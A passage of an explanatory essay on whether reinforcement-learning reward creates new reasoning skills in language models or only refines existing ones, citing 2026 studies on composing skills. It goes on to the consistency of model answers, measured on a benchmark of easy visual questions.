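In this experiment, reward clearly selected and refined existing methods without creating new ones. The model that could use both methods quickly learned which to use for which problem, and reward also made the backward method far more accurate on long problems. But neither of the models that could use only one method learned the other, though it would have greatly improved their performance.

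In a further experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues rewarded the model for solving chains of three to five linked problems. It improved only if it had already imitated some chains of two. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan's result. Step size is one possible reason, though this is a guess. Yuan's model could start with simple combinations, whereas this one went straight from single problems to chains of at least three, a jump Skinner would have expected to cause trouble. It may have solved those chains too rarely for reward to teach it anything.

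Other work from 2026 mostly supports the view that reward teaches models to combine skills. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, used an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly what the model had seen before, and reached the conclusion in their title. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. Checking the final answer also partly checked the first one, which gave the model some feedback on its working without a separate grader.

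The sceptics have good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on ordinary problems makes small models more dependable at tasks they could already do occasionally. It does not show that reward can never do more, and most of it comes from models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training runs. Yuan's experiments show that reward can produce a new combination of skills if the model has already learned the parts and the training problems require it to combine them. But those experiments used a small artificial setting, and no experiment of this kind shows how much the same process contributed to the machine-checked proofs of 2026.

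### Being right every time

Making a model choose better among its own answers may sound like a minor achievement, but it often matters more to users than a rare new success. In the two-problem example, the chance of solving the first problem four times in a row rises from 0.01 to 66 per cent. The general formula for k independent attempts is:

chance that all k are right = pᵏ

Even excellent models fall short by this measure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model has to answer correctly across repeated tries and small changes of wording or detail.

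The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they solved every group at least once. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. These models could therefore find a right answer in every group, but not reliably. The weakest model's success rate fell by 80 percentage points when it had to be right every time rather than once.

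Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, keeping only those on which a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore understate how dependable models are on easy questions in general. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, so the results are also more informative about how models handle pictures than text.

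Dependability matters most where no automatic check can pick out the one good attempt from several. Someone who asks how many mugs have no steam usually gets one answer, and would have to count the mugs to check it.
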